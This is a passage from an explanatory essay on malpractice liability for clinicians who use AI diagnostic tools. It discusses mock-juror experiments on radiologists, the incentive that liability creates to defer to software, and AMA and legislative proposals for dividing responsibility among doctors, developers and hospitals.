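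Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how the public judges such cases in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over a radiologist's failure to spot a brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality that proved to be lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). One version did not mention AI. The others varied whether AI had found the abnormality and whether the participant learned how often the AI made errors.

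AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, reports the share of participants who found the radiologist liable:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants were 23 percentage points more likely to find the radiologist liable when they read that AI had caught the bleed than when they read that AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the difference was 15 points.

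Some participants who read that AI had found the bleed also learned that half of its positive findings were false alarms. In that group, only 48.8 per cent found the radiologist liable. This result makes sense, because a radiologist who rejects one of such a tool's positive findings is right half the time. It also gives doctors a practical reason to want to know a tool's error rates.

### How liability can encourage deference

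Doctors who expect jurors to react this way have a reason to agree with software even when they doubt it. A rough calculation shows how this could harm patients. It uses the clinician from the earlier accuracy example, who corrects 60 per cent of her errors when the tool is right and abandons 30 per cent of her right answers when it is wrong. It assumes that the tool is right for 85 per cent of patients, every error is a missed bleed, every missed bleed goes to trial, and jurors decide as they did in the experiment.

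If she uses her own judgment, she misjudges 134 of 1,000 patients. In 68 of those cases she overrides the tool when it is correct, and in the other 66 she and the tool are both wrong. Jurors would find her liable about 83 times. If she always follows the tool, she misjudges 150 patients, missing 16 more bleeds, but jurors would find her liable only 75 times.

The result depends on the figures. With the verdicts from the lung cancer case, she would lose about 95 cases either way. If the tool were right only 70 per cent of the time, following it blindly would greatly increase her errors and her liability. Clinicians therefore have an incentive to defer against patients' interests only when the tool alone is nearly as good as the clinician working with it, but many good tools meet that condition.

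Most malpractice claims never reach a verdict, and real juries hear experts for both sides instead of reading a short case description. Still, lawyers and insurers consider what a jury might do when deciding whether to settle.

A second experiment by the same team, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, suggests that workflow also matters. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the researchers assigned nearly 300 mock jurors to one of two versions of a case about a missed brain bleed. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after AI had flagged it, and judged it normal. In the other, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Jurors were significantly more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once.

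Bernstein told the managed-care journal AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. Liability could therefore encourage hospitals to have clinicians judge first, which is one of the safeguards against over-reliance. But the experiment covered only cases in which the AI had found the abnormality, and nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI had missed it too (AJMC, 2026).

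### What doctors and developers want

In October 2026, provider groups responding to FDA's discussion paper on generative AI asked the agency to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. They are right about evaluation before sale, because a maker can run its software on 25,000 old records, while a doctor sees one patient at a time. FDA could demand better evidence, but it has no general power to decide who pays damages.

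Developers tend to describe their products, such as the report-drafting tools from Cognita and Aidoc, as aids to a clinician who makes the final judgment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was discussing risk, not liability, when it asked FDA to take human reviewers into account, but a developer could make a similar argument in court. The clinician can examine the patient and ask questions, and the developer cannot control whether she does.

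In a statement on the White House's AI action plan, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, supported efforts to ensure that liability "is appropriately apportioned" and to limit physicians' liability for "AI errors and performance issues". Its later framework on clinical AI liability divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can require a hospital to cover a vendor's losses from legal claims. A hospital that signs one may end up paying for the vendor's mistake.

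NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA's House of Delegates went further on 9 November 2026. The AMA will seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. It also holds that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the physician when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient.

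The first proposal would remove the penalty for overriding a correct tool, and with it the pressure to defer that the mock-juror results suggest. But it could also protect a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without looking at the scan. A law could avoid much of that problem by protecting only doctors who had considered the advice and recorded a reason for rejecting it.

The second proposal leaves a gap, because most wrong answers from a good tool are not defects in the legal sense. If the tool performed as its label stated and the doctor acted reasonably, the patient may have no successful claim against anyone. Patients already face this with drugs that have known side effects, but they may be less willing to accept it when they believed a doctor was checking the tool's answers.

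### Blame without the ability to check

The moral argument for moving liability is that people should not be blamed for errors they could not have caught. Giorgetti and colleagues apply it to clinicians who oversee AI, warning that a doctor without the time or means to exercise real control can become a "liability sponge" (Elish and Hwang's term) and absorb blame that belongs to the maker or the hospital. They write mainly about European law, but an American doctor who signs 200 software-drafted orders in a day is in the same position.

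A doctor should not be liable for following the tool when she had no way of catching its error. Malpractice law already accepts this in principle, because a doctor meets the standard of care by acting as a competent colleague would have. But jurors who know how the case ended may overestimate what she could have noticed.

Blame also depends on what "could not check" means. A doctor may be unable to inspect a neural network and still have evidence that its advice is wrong, like the nurse who knew that a patient could not manage the stairs at home. A doctor who ignores such evidence can fairly be blamed, but she has a much better defence if the evidence was an allergy on page 212 of a record that her hospital gave her two minutes to review.

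Giorgetti and colleagues also argue that software which interprets a patient's data contributes to the decision, unlike an X-ray machine that only records the patient's condition, so the doctor should not bear all the responsibility. This argument is less convincing, because a pathologist's report also interprets, and courts can ask separately whether the pathologist and the treating doctor were each careful. The main difference is that software cannot be sued, so if the maker and the hospital are also hard to sue, the doctor is the only defendant left.

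The main objection to moving liability away from clinicians is that they would have less reason to check the software's recommendations. Criterion 4 depends on their checking, so a law that excused them could weaken the safeguard that justifies the exemption. The objection is plausible, but it holds only if liability now makes clinicians check. The mock-juror results suggest that liability may instead make them agree with the software, which protects them whether or not they have checked. An insurer also usually pays the damages, and clinicians have other reasons to be careful, including concern for their patients and their licences.

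A company that expects doctors to take the blame also has less reason to pay for studies of how often they follow its software's errors. An experiment could help settle how much liability changes clinicians' behavior. Researchers could tell half of a group of doctors that they would be liable for following wrong advice, tell the other half that the maker would be, and compare how many right answers each half abandoned. They would also have to count how often each half rejected good advice, because doctors who fear liability might ignore the tool.

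A compromise is to assign liability to whoever could most easily have prevented the error. The AMA's governance framework for agentic AI, published on 13 October 2026, comes close to this. It assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, as Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. On that basis, the maker would be responsible for a fault that proper testing would have revealed, the hospital for a workload that made checking impossible, and the doctor for ignoring a symptom the patient described. The framework is not binding, however, and lawyers would still argue over cases where several parties contributed to the error.

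California has enacted a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care Could Shape Public Trust*. The duty falls on the facility, which controls the clinician's time. KFF also reports that some Democrats in the Congress that begins in January 2027 plan legislation to clarify when technology companies are liable for harmful AI output.
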